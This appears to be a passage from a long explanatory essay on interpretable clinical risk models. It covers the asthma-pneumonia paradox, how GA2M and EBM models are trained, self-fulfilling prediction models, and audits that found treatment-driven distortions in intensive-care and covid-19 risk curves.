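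The 2009 influenza pandemic provided a more detailed test. In *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2012) studied 1,520 patients at 75 UK hospitals. Among the asthmatics, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. The asthmatics did not appear to be milder cases, since similar shares of both groups had pneumonia and more asthmatics needed oxygen on admission (36.4% against 26%). *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* cites these results as evidence against the idea that asthmatics do better because they arrive less ill. But the greater need for oxygen may reflect the asthma itself, which can lower a patient's oxygen level without making the infection more severe.

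Myles and colleagues attributed the better outcomes to two other differences. Asthmatics were more likely to come to hospital within four days of their first symptoms and to be already using inhaled corticosteroids, which reduce airway inflammation. Early admission was associated with 0.60 times the odds of a severe outcome, and inhaled corticosteroids with 0.34 times the odds. This supports part of the doctors' explanation, that asthmatics got care sooner, but it does not support a special role for intensive care, which the study counted as a severe outcome.

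Dusemund and colleagues tried to test the effect of early attention by looking at patients with heart failure, who also see doctors often and have reason to seek help quickly. Among patients with pneumonia, 12.5% of those with heart failure died, compared with 9.4% of matched patients without it. The researchers concluded that early attention was unlikely to explain the asthma result. The comparison is weak because heart failure is itself dangerous, so early treatment could have saved some of these patients even though their death rate was higher.

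### Steroids, immunity and other lung disease

Doctors also treated asthmatics differently in hospital. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* reports that, among American patients in 2009, 61% of those with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of those without. About equal shares of the two groups received antiviral drugs. Treatment can therefore differ even when the use of intensive care does not, and in a model without data on steroids, their effect, good or bad, would appear as an effect of asthma.

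The evidence that steroids improve survival is inconsistent. Terraneo and colleagues found that long-term use of inhaled steroids made no difference to outcomes among the asthma patients they studied. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* examined 473 pneumonia patients with asthma, chronic bronchitis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Patients who used inhaled steroids had about twice the risk of hospital admission, but steroid use had no significant relationship with intensive care or death. Only ten patients died, too few to show much about survival.

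Zein and Erzurum proposed that asthma keeps parts of the immune system active, which may help the body clear an infection before it spreads. The benefit in urinary and skin infections is consistent with this idea. HealthDay's *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) reports another consistent result from the same research, that people with other allergic conditions had a similar reduction in risk. But the research compared patients already in hospital, so differences in who gets admitted could still explain part of the result.

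Doctors can also confuse asthma with COPD, and some patients have both. In the Swiss data, COPD patients with pneumonia died slightly less often than their matched controls, at 5.8% against 6.7%. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia* also found lower mortality with COPD in Missouri hospitals, at 16.5% against 18.6%. These gaps are much smaller than the Swiss gap for asthma, so mislabeling COPD as asthma would tend to weaken the asthma pattern and is unlikely to have created it. Mislabeling asthma as COPD could strengthen the pattern if doctors tended to write "asthma" for younger patients with healthier lungs and "chronic lung disease" for the rest.

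### Missing notes coded as "no asthma"

The pneumonia database used one code for both "no asthma" and "not mentioned", so the comparison group may have included some asthmatics. If clerks and doctors missed asthma at random, the two groups' risks would look more alike, so random gaps cannot explain why asthma appeared to lower risk.

Missing records could make asthma appear to lower risk if the sickest patients' histories are missing most often. Suppose that 1,000 asthmatics arrive with pneumonia. Of the 100 who are too ill to give a medical history, 40 die, and of the other 900, 60 die. The true death rate is 10%. If asthma goes unrecorded for the 100 who could not give a history, the recorded asthmatics have a death rate of only 6.7%, and the other 40 deaths are counted among patients without asthma. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the effect in the original data, because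 the same code covers patients without asthma and patients whose asthma was not recorded.

Studies that rely on hospital diagnosis codes, like those from Switzerland and the United States, may have a similar weakness. The Spanish study, which followed patients as they arrived, was less prone to it and found no difference in mortality. But it included too few asthmatics to show that recording gaps explain why asthma appeared to lower risk.

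### Which explanations would make the rule dangerous?

The explanations have different consequences for an asthmatic whom a hospital might send home. An advantage from an active immune system, or from an inhaler the patient keeps using, might continue at home, but one from intensive care or hospital steroids would disappear. If the pattern comes from easier admission or incomplete notes, an asthmatic was never safer than another patient with equally severe pneumonia, and the rule would understate the risk in any setting.

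The research suggests several causes, and earlier care and differences in admission are among the better supported. Intensive care alone doesn't seem to explain the lower risk, at least for patients in recent decades. These findings don't make the asthma rule safe to use. A hospital would need evidence that the lower risk persists without hospital care, and none of these studies compared outcomes for similar asthmatics at home and in hospital.

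### Predicting what a decision will do

To separate the two kinds of risk, statisticians write Y₁ for the outcome a patient would have with a treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it. An ordinary risk model estimates the risk under the treatment policy the hospital followed when it collected the data. A model for prediction under intervention estimates the risk under a stated policy, such as treating all similar patients or treating none of them. For the invented asthmatics, an ordinary model gives 7.4%. A prediction under intervention gives 6% with intensive care and 20% without it, and the difference of 14 percentage points is the effect of the treatment. Such predictions require data on treatment and assumptions about why some patients received it, so developers often settle for ordinary models.

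van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyzed what happens when a hospital acts on an ordinary model. They cite the 1997 pneumonia paper as an early source for the idea that using a model is itself an intervention. Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner. The model had ranked them as the worst cases, and its ranking looks as good as before, or better.

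The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. The radiotherapy model is both. In simulations, the researchers found harmful self-fulfilling models even when the treatment helped patients on average, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The asthma rule would be harmful but not self-fulfilling. Every patient in the pneumonia data was in hospital, so if admission counts as the treatment, the old policy was to treat everyone. The new policy would admit only patients with a high predicted risk. The paper proves that, for a model with one yes-or-no input, such a change lowers the AUC if treatment lowers the risk of death in every group. In the invented example, sending the asthmatics home raises their death rate to 20%, but the model still ranks them as safer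 than the others, so the AUC falls from 0.519 to 0.465.

A hospital that monitored its model could notice that drop, but only after patients had died. It would also need to count deaths at home. The pneumonia database recorded only deaths in hospital, so a hospital that kept using that measure would miss asthmatics who died after it sent them home.

A model's AUC can fall because using the model saved lives. Suppose that nobody received a treatment before, and a model now directs it to the patients at highest risk. If the treatment works, fewer of them die, so the model appears to have ranked them too high and its AUC falls. To interpret the change, the hospital must know how it treated these patients before.

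Calibration has the same problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the hospital treats patients as it did before, or it has changed treatment only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. If a change in care alters a group's death rate, the old prediction for that group becomes wrong. A hospital that required stable calibration would therefore reject any model that had improved its patients' survival.

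These proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model has one yes-or-no input and the old policy treated either everyone or no one. The invented hospitals do not fit this case, because they gave intensive care to some patients in each group and not to others. The paper leaves such cases to later work. It recommends evaluating a model with a trial that gives it to some caregivers, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

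The paper appeared in *Patterns* in 2025, and later work took up the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that developers judge most hospital early-warning systems by predictive accuracy, and that no mechanism holds anyone accountable for whether patients benefit. It also notes that mortality fell after one such system was introduced, so accurate predictions can help when they lead to better care. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) argues that developers should measure a system's full effect in the setting where people use it, including its effect on how they make decisions.

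Retraining the model on newer records would not reliably solve the problem. Once the invented hospital had sent its asthmatics home, new data that included deaths at home would show that 20% of them died. A retrained model would rate them as high risk, the hospital would admit them again, and intensive care would bring their death rate back to 7.4%. The next model would again learn that asthma lowers risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one way to obtain data free of this feedback by withholding the model's recommended treatment from a selected group of patients. If that meant keeping pneumonia patients who needed hospital care out of hospital, it would raise the same ethical objection as the trial that Cooper and colleagues rejected.

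## What did a readable model find in the same pneumonia data in 2015?

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the records of the 14,199 inpatients and read its plots. They found the asthma rule again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s project had not recognized. The GA2M ranked patients slightly better than the other models they tried, so its readability did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

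### Fitting one input at a time

The training method came from two earlier papers. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) compared ways of learning the shape functions of a GAM and got the best results from very small decision trees. Each tree divides the range of a single input into a few intervals and gives each interval a number. A tree with two leaves might split age at 70, giving one number to everyone below 70 and another to everyone above.

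At the start, every shape function is zero, so all patients have the same predicted risk. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted probability.
2. Take one input, such as age, and fit a small tree that predicts the residuals from that input alone.
3. Add the tree's numbers to the shape function for that input.
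4. Move on to the next input, and return to the first one after the last.

Suppose the predicted risk is 10% for everyone, and half the patients are over 70. Of these, 14% died, compared with 6% of the younger half. The residuals average +0.04 for the older patients and −0.04 for the younger ones. The program converts these averages to log odds by dividing them by p(1 − p), here 0.09, which gives +0.44 and −0.44. It then adds a small fraction of each to the age curve. Nori and colleagues recommend 0.01 for the EBM, so the first tree would move the curve by 0.0044. As the curve improves, the residuals shrink and later trees add less. If age were the only input, the curve would settle near +0.38 for the older patients and −0.55 for the younger ones, where the predicted risks match the death rates.

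Nori and colleagues say that the order of the inputs doesn't matter because the steps are so small, and that rotating through the inputs reduces the problems caused by correlations between them. Suppose that asthma and wheezing, which are both inputs in the pneumonia data, always occurred together. A program that fitted asthma completely before fitting wheezing would attribute the whole effect to asthma. Small alternating steps would attribute about half to each. This avoids an arbitrary choice between the inputs, but a person reading the plots would see two mild rules instead of one strong one.

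A single tree can depend heavily on which patients are in the training data. Lou and colleagues therefore used bagging. At each step, they drew 100 random samples from the training patients, fitted a tree to each sample and averaged the results. To decide when to stop, they held back a fifth of the training data and checked when further rounds no longer helped.

Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds of bagging for the pneumonia model and calculated error bars for each curve from the variation between rounds. They drew the bars one standard deviation above and below the curve because bagging tends to underestimate the uncertainty of complex models, and they preferred bars that were too wide to ones that were too narrow.

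Lou and colleagues found that trees with two to four leaves worked best, because larger trees fitted noise in the training data. On average across 11 real datasets, the best tree-based GAM had about 5% less error than a GAM built from smooth curves. Random forests, which average many large trees, had about 16% less error than the smooth-curve GAM. Because the GAMs had no terms for combinations of inputs, they could not match the random forests.

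### Choosing pairs from what is left over

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added those pairwise terms in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. Their program trains the single-input curves until they stop improving, then freezes them. It looks for useful pairs of inputs only in the residuals, which are what the curves could not explain.

To rank the pairs, the researchers developed a method called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts the range of each input once, which divides the patients into four groups. It predicts every patient's residual as the average for that patient's group and adds up the squared errors:

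Σ (patient's residual − average residual of the patient's group)²

For each pair, FAST tries the possible combinations of cuts and keeps the smallest total, then ranks the pairs with the smallest totals highest. For example, after the first stage, the residuals average about zero for young patients as a whole and for cancer patients as a whole. But if young patients with cancer die more often than the two separate curves predict, their group still has a positive average residual, and age and cancer rank high as a pair.

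The program then trains terms for the top-ranked pairs, again by fitting small tree-like pieces to what remains unexplained. Caruana and colleagues kept ten pairs, a number they chose by testing on held-back training data. Caruana notes in his slides that the method is meant to put as much of each effect as possible into the single-input curves, where a reader is more likely to see it.

FAST is quick but can pick the wrong pairs. On an artificial problem with ten inputs and 10,000 records, it took about ten seconds and ranked ten of the 11 true pairs at the top of its list, while the most accurate rival took almost a week. In a harder test with 100 inputs, and so 4,950 pairs, Lou and colleagues found that FAST needed about a million records to rank the pairs reasonably well. Correlated inputs can also produce false pairs. If A and B interact and C is strongly correlated with B, then A and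 C will seem to interact too. In one such experiment, the false pair's weight fell quickly once the program trained all the chosen pairs together. This limits the harm to predictions, but a pair term in the model does not prove that the two findings interact medically.

On ten datasets, adding pairs reduced the GAM's average error by between 16% and 19%, close to what random forests achieved.

### The EBM in current software

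The EBM is a faster implementation of the GA2M. It keeps the rotation, the small steps, the bagging and the automatic choice of pairs, but some details have changed. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the documentation for the version that predicts numerical outcomes, lists the standard settings as two-leaf trees, 16 rounds of bagging and 0.9 times as many pairs as inputs. With the 46 pneumonia inputs, this would give about 41 pair terms, compared with ten in the 2015 model.

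The training procedure also changed in February 2024. Until then, the program visited the inputs strictly in rotation. It now also takes "greedy" steps, which go to whichever input is expected to bring the largest improvement, and begins with several hundred rounds that set a smooth basic shape for each curve. According to InterpretML, this can improve accuracy but may change the curves. A hospital that retrained a model on the same records with newer software could therefore see different plots. It can turn off the greedy steps to reproduce the older behaviour.

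### Jumps that smooth curves hide

Statisticians have traditionally built GAMs from splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple pieces. To keep a spline from following every accident in the data, the program adds a penalty for bending:

prediction error + λ Σ ∫ f_j″(x)² dx

The second derivative f_j″ measures how sharply a curve bends, and a larger λ forces the curves closer to straight lines. A sudden jump requires very sharp bending, so the penalty spreads it out into a gentle slope. A curve built from trees has no such penalty and is a series of flat steps, so it can jump wherever the death rate does.

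In medicine, a jump in risk often has a cause, such as a treatment that doctors start at a particular test value. The death rate can then change abruptly at that value even if the illness gets worse gradually. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the pneumonia records with an EBM. They found that risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, and they suggest that doctors were following a rule based on that number.

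Caruana and colleagues also fitted a spline GAM to the pneumonia data. It showed the main trends, such as the rise in risk with age and with high fever, but missed finer detail in the curves. Its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression than the GA2M's, so they concluded that the extra detail probably reflects something real. That is reasonable for the detail as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular jump is real, because trees can also produce a jump from a handful of unusual patients.

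### Accuracy on the two hospital tasks

Caruana and colleagues tested the method on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
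| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The models' AUCs differ only slightly on the pneumonia task. The test set contained roughly 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01 by the usual formula. The differences between models are more certain than this suggests, because all the models were tested on the same patients, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. The GA2M's lead over the GAM could easily be chance. The readmission test set was much larger, with about 9,000 readmissions, so the lead over logistic regression and the near tie with boosted trees are both reliable there.

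Much of the GA2M's advantage on pneumonia seems to come from the shapes of its curves. The logistic regression used the experts' ranges from the 1990s project. When the researchers gave the GA2M those same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its 0.014 lead over logistic regression.

The comparison does not include a neural network, but the old networks' lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them at an AUC of about 0.86, roughly level with the GA2M. In his 2017 talk, Caruana also says the new model is as accurate as the best of the old networks. If so, the team gave up some accuracy for a readable model in the 1990s but would not have had to twenty years later. Later comparisons with stronger black-box models help show whether this holds more widely.

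### Three conditions that appear protective

The 2015 paper shows the curves for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain but doesn't give their sizes in the text. Lengerich and colleagues estimated them ten years later from the same records, after adjusting for the other recorded findings. The last column below applies their estimates to a patient who would otherwise have a 10% risk of death.

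| Condition | Reduction in the odds of death | Predicted risk if otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| History of chest pain | more than 30% | below 7.2% |
| Asthma | 20% | 8.2% |
| Chronic lung disease | 18% | 8.4% |

The effects on the odds multiply, so a patient with all three conditions would have less than half the odds of death of a similar patient with none (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.46). A risk of 10% would fall to less than 5%.

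Asthma lowers the score by about 0.22, less than half the 0.49 in the invented example above. If a hospital sent home patients with a predicted risk below 1%, then because of the asthma rule it would also send home asthmatics whose other findings gave a risk between 1% and about 1.25%. For patients with all three conditions, the range would extend to at least 2.1%. These ranges compare the readable model with one that ignores the three conditions. If asthma raises the untreated risk, as the doctors believed, the correct score would be higher than the second model's, and the hospital would wrongly send home more patients than the ranges suggest.

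Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care also explained the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. They wrote that they would remove or edit the two new terms if further investigation confirmed this, but the paper reports no such investigation.

The chest-pain rule supports the 1990s team's worry about patterns the rule learner had missed. According to Caruana's talk, the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, although the pattern was stronger than the one for asthma. He believes the network had learned the chest-pain pattern, but nobody appears to have tested this.

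Caruana's accounts differ on one of the conditions. The 2015 paper lists chronic lung disease, but his 2017 talk and slides list heart disease instead. Both could be right, since the records include two kinds of heart disease and the 2015 paper shows only 28 of the model's 56 terms. The 2025 analysis confirms the pattern for chronic lung disease.

Lengerich and colleagues report that the three effects appear in every type of model they used, so the EBM is unlikely to have created them. They found a similar reversal for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. A level above 5 mg/dL indicates advanced kidney failure, yet in the pneumonia records it was associated with better survival. A hospital that trusted the curve might give less care to patients like those who had survived because doctors treated them intensively.

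Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under current care should keep the asthma term, because it makes the forecasts more accurate.

### Risk at 67, 86 and over 100

The age curve had several unexpected details. Risk jumps a little at age 67 and again at 86, then stays about level before falling above 100. In his slides, Caruana sums up this drop as "Age 105 is safer than Age 95".

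Most of the patients were between 60 and 90, and the error bars around 67 are fairly narrow, so the jump at 67 may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that it reflects retirement, which can change how active people are, what health insurance they have and how soon they seek care. They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realizing it, or may be an accident of the data, since the error bars are wider at that age. They propose training on a different sample to see whether it persists.

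"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" describes the drop in predicted risk above age 100 as probably not real. Very few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars are wide enough to be consistent with a flat line. The paper also mentions that people who live past 100 may be unusually robust. In either case, a doctor would have little reason to give a 101-year-old a lower risk score than a 95-year-old based on so few patients.

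Error bars can reveal a problem with a rule like this one, but not with the asthma rule, because the low death rate among asthmatics was a real pattern in the records. More patients of the same kind would only have narrowed the error bars. Someone with medical knowledge has to notice that the asthma rule makes no sense as a guide to treatment.

### Zeros in place of missing measurements

Two of the stranger curves arose because the database recorded both normal and unmentioned findings as zero. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, was zero for most patients, and the GA2M gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The model's risk estimates therefore reflected doctors' judgement as well as patients' kidney function. If a hospital later ordered the test less often to save money, sicker patients would also have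 zeros, and the model would underestimate their risk.

Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients. The curve was high for very slow rates of 10 to 30 and for fast rates of 125 to 200, with a flat stretch between them. The researchers looked into the flat stretch and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. The database had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and stored it as zero.

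This could cause trouble in a hospital that records actual heart rates. A patient with a healthy rate of 80 would get the model's score for 80 instead of its score for zero, which it had learned from the 91% of patients coded that way. The score for 80 falls in the gap and depends on data from patients with very slow or very fast hearts. Caruana and colleagues asked what the model should predict in this range but left the question open. The AUC did not reveal the problem because the test data also used zeros for these patients.

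Current software can handle missing values separately in each curve. This helps only if the records distinguish a missing value from a normal one, which the pneumonia database did not.

### A model with 4,456 terms

The readmission model was a much harder test of readability. The data came from a large hospital and included 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 for training and 100,823 from 2013 for testing. Of these patients, 8.91% returned within 30 days. Each patient had 3,956 inputs, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. Even with only ten rounds of bagging, training took two to three days on ten computers.

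The finished model had 4,456 terms, presumably one for each input plus 500 pairs. The pairs are somewhat suspect because Lou and colleagues had found in 2013 that FAST performs poorly when pairs outnumber records, and here the roughly 7.8 million possible pairs outnumbered the training patients 40 to 1.

For a model with fewer than 100 terms, Caruana and colleagues recommend showing a reader every plot, along with the number of patients at each value and links to medical information. For the readmission model, they explained the predictions for three patients, listing the six terms that had raised each patient's score the most, rather than trying to examine the whole model.

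One patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The top four terms were counts of hospital stays: 40 in all, 19 in the past year, ten in the past six months and four in the past three months. Two other terms reflected large amounts of an antibiotic and of a drug for high blood pressure and angina. A second patient, also at 93%, had received six drugs that together suggested aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that was not responding well. A third had an ordinary risk of 9%, mainly from cancers and growths that doctors can often treat successfully.

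These lists would probably help a doctor understand why the model had flagged someone, but they are incomplete. The first patient's six terms add up to about 1.5 points, while the patient's total score was nearly 5 points above the baseline, so more than two thirds of the increase came from terms that were not listed. The researchers say that fewer than 100 terms often matter for a given patient, which is still a lot to read at a bedside. Even the researchers seem to have misread the scores when they write that the second patient's six terms, which also total about 1.5 points, triple the odds of readmission. An increase of 1.5 points multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

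### Can anyone audit the whole model?

Caruana and colleagues conclude that the readmission model is "surprisingly intelligible" and that people can understand both its predictions for single patients and the model as a whole. Their evidence supports the claim about single patients better than the claim about the whole model. In 2012, three of them wrote that even linear models become unintelligible with hundreds of terms.

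Reading explanations patient by patient is a poor way to find a rule like the one about asthma. Each explanation lists the terms that raise the patient's risk first, so the asthma rule, which lowers risk, would appear near the bottom. A doctor could also miss a rule by chance. If it affects one patient in 1,000, a doctor who reads the explanations for 100 random patients has only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

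Sorting the terms by importance has a similar weakness. Lou and colleagues measured a term's importance by its standard deviation across patients. A rule that lowers the score by 2 points for one patient in 200 has a standard deviation of 0.14, although it could cut a patient's odds to about a seventh of what they were. A harmless term that separates two equal halves of the patients by 0.6 points has a standard deviation of 0.30, so it ranks higher. Caruana and colleagues recommend combining several measures, including the largest contribution a term can make for any patient, which would move such a rule up the list.

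A person could in principle audit all 4,456 terms, though the researchers did not attempt it. At one minute per plot, the audit would take about 74 hours, or nearly two working weeks. A hospital could do this before using a model on thousands of people, but the reader might become less alert over that time.

Lengerich and colleagues wrote two statistical tests that search every curve automatically. One compares how well a jump and a straight line fit the data across the same interval, and the other looks for places where a curve changes direction. These tests could flag the age and creatinine curves for a person to check. They would not flag asthma, because a yes-or-no input has only two values and its curve cannot change direction. For such inputs, a list of every diagnosis that lowers predicted risk might work better.

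The few readmission curves that the researchers examined contained similar patterns. A small number of recent outpatient visits raises the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowers it, because many of these patients are on dialysis and see medical staff once or twice a week. Newborns up to two months old also have a lower risk than older infants, partly because hospitals keep newborns who seem to be in danger. In both cases the patients look safe because of the care they already receive. The thousands of curves that the researchers didn't examine may well have contained more of these patterns.

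### Curves change when the inputs change

The model learned only correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading cause and effect into its plots, which people are tempted to do because the plots are so easy to read. The jump at 67, for example, might come from overfitting, another input, something the database did not record, or a real change in people's lives at that age, and the plot alone cannot show which.

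They add that adding or removing inputs and retraining the model would change the curves for the remaining inputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that wheezing raises the score by 0.2 and asthma lowers it by 0.3, and that half the patients who wheeze have asthma but nobody else does. A model with both inputs will show both effects. If the developers remove asthma and retrain, the curve for wheezing will average the patients who have asthma (−0.1) with those who don't (+0.2), and show about +0.05. Wheezing now looks almost harmless on the plot, although the patients are the same, because the wheezing term includes part of the asthma rule.

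Adding an input can move an effect out of an existing curve. Caruana's slides suggest that the pneumonia data should have included a variable for retirement. With that variable, the jump at 67 might move from the age curve to the effect of retirement. An audit is therefore valid only for the version of the model that the auditors read. If a hospital later adds a laboratory test and retrains the model, a curve that the auditors approved can contain a rule they never saw.

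## What have later audits of hospital models found?

Since 2015, researchers have examined the curves of models for intensive care, childbirth, covid-19 and surgery, and found at least one in each area that could mislead a doctor. Many of these rules probably come from treatment, as the asthma rule may have. Others come from the way hospitals record missing tests or from small numbers of patients, and a few may be real medical discoveries. A curve alone seldom reveals the cause, so the more useful audits also looked at other evidence.

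### How treatment marks a curve

Lengerich and colleagues made the broadest search for treatment effects in a 2025 paper that reanalyzed the pneumonia records. They looked for jumps in risk like the one at a systolic blood pressure of 80, which can appear where doctors start treatment at a round number. Two common intensive-care scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have such a cutoff for creatinine, at 3.5 mg/dL. They also looked for reversals, where risk falls when it should keep rising.

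In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment rises by 5 percentage points for each unit of a blood test. With treatment, the risk is 12% at every test value, so treatment helps everyone with a value above 2.4. Doctors with a strict cutoff treat everyone at 4 or above and nobody below, while doctors with a loose cutoff treat a growing share of patients as the value rises.

| Test value | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Observed risk, strict cutoff | Share treated, loose cutoff | Observed risk, loose cutoff |
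|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 12% | 15% | 10% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 12% | 90% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 30% | 12% | 12% | 100% | 12% |

With the strict cutoff, the observed risk climbs to almost 20% just below 4 and then drops to 12%. With the loose cutoff, it peaks near 4 and then declines, so a patient with a value of 6 looks safer than one with a value of 3. Under both policies, most patients with a value of 3 go untreated and have a 15% risk, which treatment would have cut to 12%. Lengerich and colleagues call this difference excess risk and see jumps and reversals as hints that doctors could save more patients by moving the cutoff.

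Their own simulations covered eight cases, combining strict and loose cutoffs with four assumptions about what a treatment does: flatten the risk, limit it, lower the test value itself, or help everyone equally. All the distortions that appeared were either jumps or reversals. The simulations show that treatment can produce these shapes, but other causes can too.

A well-placed treatment cutoff causes neither a jump nor a reversal in observed risk. If the doctors in the example treated everyone above 2.4, the observed risk would rise to 12% and stay there. A model trained on these records would predict a 12% risk for a patient with a value of 6, whose risk without treatment is 30%. Searching for jumps and reversals would not reveal this problem, so the method finds badly placed cutoffs but can miss the patients who depend most on their treatment.

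### A test for jumps and a test for reversals

To test for a jump, the program takes one step in a curve and replaces it with a straight slope between the neighbouring points. It then compares how well the two versions fit the patients' outcomes:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the slope)

Suppose there are 1,000 patients on each side of a cutoff, and 20% of those below it and 12% of those above it died. T is then about 4.0, so the outcomes are roughly 57 times as probable under a step at the cutoff as under a steady decline from 20% to 12%. With 100 patients on each side and the same death rates, T is only 0.4 and the ratio is 1.5, so it would be hard to tell a step from a steady decline.

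The test for reversals calculates the slope of the curve around each point:

s_j = (y_{j+1} − y_{j−1}) / (t_{j+1} − t_{j−1})

Here t is the test value and y is the height of the curve. The program keeps only the sign of each slope, ignores flat stretches, and looks for a place where a run of positive slopes is followed by a run of negative ones. It treats a slight decline the same as a steep one, so a person still has to judge whether the reversal matters.

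Lengerich and colleagues searched the risk curves only for peaks. They left out valleys because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a test, with higher risk on both sides. A peak followed by a fall has no such natural explanation. They refitted each model to 100 random resamples of the patients to see how much the results varied.

### Creatinine, sodium, urea and age in intensive care

They then applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 stays, and the records run from the early 2000s to 2019. Because all the patients came from one hospital, the researchers could look for signs that its care had changed.

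| Input | Shape of the risk curve | Change between older and newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then level up to 100 | The rise became much smaller |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | The first three smoothed out, but the one at 80 remained |
| Sodium | Lowest from 135 to 145 mEq/L, higher on both sides, but declining beyond 150 | Present in all three versions |
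| Creatinine | Highest from 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falling | The fall became stronger |

The sodium curve is the clearest example of a dangerous reversal. A sodium level above 155 is severely abnormal, but the model predicts a lower risk for it than for a level of 145, at the top of the healthy range. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first could delay treatment for a patient with severely raised sodium. The creatinine curve would have a similar effect on patients with the worst kidney function. APACHE II does not have this error because its points do not fall as creatinine rises above the normal range.

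Lengerich and colleagues attribute the fading of the urea effect to better treatment and to doctors' use of scores that combine urea with other findings. This is plausible, but the models may not have had identical inputs, because the researchers used inputs shared by at least two of the three versions. An input's curve can change when a model's other inputs change. The kinds of patients admitted to intensive care may also have changed over the years.

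### What the treatment records can show

For the newest version of MIMIC, the researchers also had treatment records. They estimated how the chance of receiving a treatment varied with each test value and compared the result with the risk curve. Doctors gave more water, dilute fluids and electrolytes around a sodium level of 150, where risk begins to decline. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL.

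The check confirms that doctors changed their treatment in roughly the creatinine range where the risk fell. If they had used dialysis at the same rate at every creatinine level, dialysis could not have explained the drop.

Risk falls at high creatinine levels, where dialysis is more common, but this doesn't prove that dialysis caused the fall. A person with long-standing kidney failure can have a creatinine level of 8 mg/dL on an ordinary day, while someone whose kidneys have just failed may reach only 4 and be much more ill. Risk could then fall at high levels because the patients there are more stable, and dialysis would still be more common among them. The two patterns also match only loosely, since risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, where dialysis has already become more common. Hospitals give many treatments, so a search through the records may find one whose use happens to rise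 where risk falls.

Lengerich and colleagues also suggest that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the care that the sickest patients receive. The treatment records cannot show whether this is true, because a treatment that helps at a creatinine level of 8 may do more harm than good at 3. The researchers acknowledge that only prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned change in care, could establish the causal link.

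### Treatment effects in covid-19, pregnancy and surgery

A similar step had appeared in an earlier model of death from covid-19. Lengerich, Nunnally and colleagues (2022), in *Automated interpretable discovery of heterogeneous treatment effectiveness*, used records of more than 3,000 patients who were in hospital between March and August 2020. The risk dropped abruptly at a creatinine level of 4 mg/dL, a common threshold for starting dialysis. The model was accurate, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.859 for logistic regression, so its test results did not reveal the problem.

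The most protective item in a patient's history was a replaced heart valve. The researchers suspected that anticoagulants explained this, because people with replaced valves often take them for life and covid-19 can cause dangerous blood clots. The second most protective item, low-dose aspirin or a similar drug, fits this explanation. If so, the protection would continue at home for as long as the patient kept taking the medicine. But doctors may also have admitted people with heart problems when their covid-19 was still mild. The researchers left both terms in the model and used it as a baseline for estimating which hospital treatments had helped which patients.

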